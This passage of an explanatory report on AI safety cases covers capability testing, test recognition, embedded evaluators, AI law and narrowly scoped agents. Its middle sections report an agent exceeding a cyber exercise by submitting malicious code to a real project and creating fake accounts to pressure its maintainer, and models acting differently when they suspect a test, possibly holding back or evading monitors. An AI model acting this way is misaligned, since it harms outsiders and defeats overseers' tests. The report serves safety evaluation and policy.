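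1. An attacker has to get into the network, gain an administrator's powers and then spread to other machines.
2. The test exercises are easier than a real attack, so any agent capable of the attack would also pass them.
3. The agent failed all 60 attempts at the exercises.
4. The testers got the best performance the agent is capable of.

The first premise fails if the developer has overlooked another route, such as persuading an employee to hand over a password. The second premise is less certain than it seems because an exercise may not include the careless staff that a real company may have.

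The third premise is true but weak. Sixty failures show, with 95% confidence, that the agent succeeds in fewer than about 5% of attempts. If the true rate were 5%, someone who ran the agent 100 times would almost certainly succeed at least once. The developer could strengthen the premise by running more tests, but it would need about 58,000 failures in a row to show that 1,000 attempts would have at most a 5% chance of producing any success.

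The fourth premise is the weakest, and more tests wouldn't strengthen it. The agent may have failed because the testers gave it poor instructions or because it was holding back. It might succeed next month when somebody connects it to a better tool. Even fifty-eight thousand failures under such conditions would be no evidence of how the agent would perform with good instructions, full effort and better tools.

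A developer can reduce this doubt by training a copy of the model specifically for the exercises, or by letting an outside team try. A wide margin is better still. If the copy can't get into the network even with hints, the conclusion can still hold if its ability has been somewhat underestimated. If the copy gets in, gains administrator privileges and runs out of time while spreading, the developer should probably not make the claim.

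Some inability arguments, which claim that a system is safe because it can't cause a given harm, no longer work. Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated security exercises and recorded whether they attacked outsiders unrelated to the task. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, their written reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles rather than the harm. Those runs would count as evidence of safety in an inability argument, even though a more capable version might get past the obstacles.

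### When the system recognises the test

In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had deliberately fitted diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. An AI model can also learn to recognise tests, even if nobody intends it to, so a good result may show only how the model behaves in tests.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concerns a July test in which AISI asked models to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network, with internet access on and some safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer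 into accepting it. AISI says this caused no real-world harm. Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character.

Järviniemi and colleagues then replayed the incident in a safe simulation, adding to the model's notes up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, though it usually answered correctly when asked whether this would harm a real person. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued in three of 25 runs. Most of the other models tested showed a similar gap between answers and actions. An agent's answers about what it would do, or whether an action is wrong, are therefore poor evidence of what it will do halfway through a long task.

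If a model recognises that it is being tested, the results can overstate or understate the danger. The model may do things it would avoid with real people because it believes its surroundings are simulated, or it may behave unusually well because it realises someone is checking its conduct.

Both problems affected the 100 exercises. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% its reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated. Among newer Anthropic models, the rate of attempts fell to 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. These models were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to raise the possibility that their conduct was being tested, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

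The difference matters for a safety case. Opus 5.5 made no such attempt in 300 runs, which would normally show, with 95% confidence, a rate below 1%. But if it had recognised 90% of the runs as tests and always behaved well in those, only the other 30 would be evidence of its ordinary conduct, and the upper bound at the same confidence would be almost 10%. Researchers usually detect this recognition by reading the model's reasoning, so they may miss cases where the model suspected a test but didn't write that down.

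AISI recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model called the situation a simulation. This is sensible, because models also mistake real work for a simulation. OpenAI has reported signs of this in 0.76% of a model's internal traffic. A model's suspicion that it is being tested therefore weakens the evidence from good behaviour much more than the evidence from bad behaviour.

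Monitoring an agent in use avoids some of these problems but again raises the problem of shared blind spots. Anthropic concluded that one of its monitors would probably have missed a separate incident because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

Anthropic believes that the misbehaviour in its own incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack and additional safeguards are on. This may well be right, but Järviniemi and colleagues studied only security exercises, so their results neither support nor refute it. Evidence from ordinary use is needed to support the claim.

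### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to receive a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a model can cause harm inside the company long before the company sells it. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can assess by testing the model alone.

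Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like" access for a team from METR. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. The terms vary, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually full account of one agreement.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
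|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk staff | A handful of models, with selected evaluations and safety documents |
| Length | Ongoing | Six weeks from early December |
| Control over publication | No veto, but Anthropic can remove information in set categories | Transluce edits its report, but OpenAI can request removals, and results on internal-only models stay private |
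| Right to comment on removals | METR can say whether it thinks they are justified | Transluce can say whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

OpenAI also approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators access comparable to an employee's, but Transluce says its access falls short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but considers the promise unmet. Apollo Research has a longer pilot, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A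 Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

Anthropic's terms have improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed an August report for METR under an earlier agreement that let Anthropic veto the review, though the company removed nothing. Yet better access doesn't always let the public see more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers know that something is missing, which is a real gain, but they have to take METR's word for what the missing evidence showed.

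Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident examiners at large banks. The access is comparable, but a bank examiner has more authority, because the examiner works for a regulator that can impose penalties and the bank can't send the examiner away. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that Anthropic could withdraw any power METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and doubts that they would meet the independence rules for accountants.

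Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. People expect similar safeguards of accredited assessors, but the company still chooses its assessor, and neither METR nor Transluce can stop a release. Embedded evaluation can reveal much more than outsiders could find out before, but it doesn't replace an authority that can refuse permission.

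### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Most providers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026.

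The Act doesn't require official approval before release. The closest thing to a safety case comes from a voluntary code of practice, under which developers of the riskiest models set risk thresholds, explain in a report why each model is acceptable and normally arrange an outside evaluation. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is debatable whether the Act applies when an agent harms outsiders during its developer's own tests.

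California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state. They must also disclose how far outside evaluators helped assess a new model, but they don't have to use any. Much of the law concerns catastrophes, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from one incident. Developers might therefore not have to report an agent that attacked a small software project without hurting anyone. New York's RAISE Act, due to apply from January 2027, is broadly similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

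These laws require developers to state what they do about risk. A developer that ignores its own published framework can face penalties, and an injured person could use the framework as evidence. But the laws don't require anyone to agree that the framework is adequate.

#### Licensed private verifiers

Some legislators would fill this gap with private verifiers. The state would license expert organisations to review developers that volunteered, and those that passed would get some protection in lawsuits over harm from their models. In California, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 followed this plan. Its original version let the Attorney General license the verifiers and made certification a defence to claims for personal injury and property damage.

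The plan would give developers a safe harbour if a private verifier approved them. The strongest argument for it is that few governments can hire enough people who understand frontier models, or rewrite official tests every time a new model appears. Private verifiers could do both, and several could compete to develop better methods. The safe harbour would give developers a reason to grant them access. The embedded evaluators have already shown that companies can let outsiders see sensitive material without publishing all of it.

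Critics can point to the breast-implant scandal, in which a manufacturer deceived the certifier it was paying. Verifiers that compete for customers may do so by being lenient, and the state could take years to notice. Suppose models approved by a strict verifier cause one serious incident in every 50 years of use, and models approved by a lenient one cause one in every ten. After five years of use, there would still be a 61% chance that the lenient verifier's models had caused no serious incidents.

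Test recognition makes the bargain harder to justify. The injured person would lose some or all of a claim because a model had behaved well under review, and the verifier might be unable to tell whether the model had detected the review. For agents, a fairer bargain would protect developers only against claims about harms that the verifier had properly examined, and the protection would end if the developer withheld evidence or the model changed significantly. The state could also assign verifiers to developers, so that developers could not choose a lenient one.

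California's legislature did not pass SB 813 in 2025, and the bill would have to be reintroduced if it did not pass by the end of August 2026. No state had enacted a bargain of this kind by the end of 2025.

### Narrowing the task

A company can avoid many of these problems by giving its agent less to do. Suppose the taxi company wants an agent to decide when each of its 200 cars should go to the depot to charge. The agent can read battery levels and bookings, but the only commands it can issue are to send a car to the depot and to return it to service.

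This agent has an ODD. The list of its hazards is short, and includes diverting a car with a passenger on board, letting a battery run flat and leaving too few cars on the road. The company can also compare the agent with the staff who now do the job. If they make one bad decision in 500, and the agent makes 3,000 decisions without a mistake, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the agent's error rate is below one in 1,000. At 400 decisions a day, this test takes about eight days, so the company can repeat it for each new version of the model.

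It also matters less whether the agent can recognise tests. The company can let it make decisions about real cars while staff check each decision before it takes effect, so there is no artificial test to recognise. A simple program can reject any command that would divert a passenger, and engineers can prove that this program works regardless of how the agent behaves.

The limits must be built into the software and the agent's permissions, not just into its instructions. Mythos 5 had a defined target and went beyond it, and AISI concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. If the taxi company later gives its agent a web browser to look up road closures, the agent will be able to reach people and systems that the list of hazards doesn't cover, and the company will have to reopen the case.
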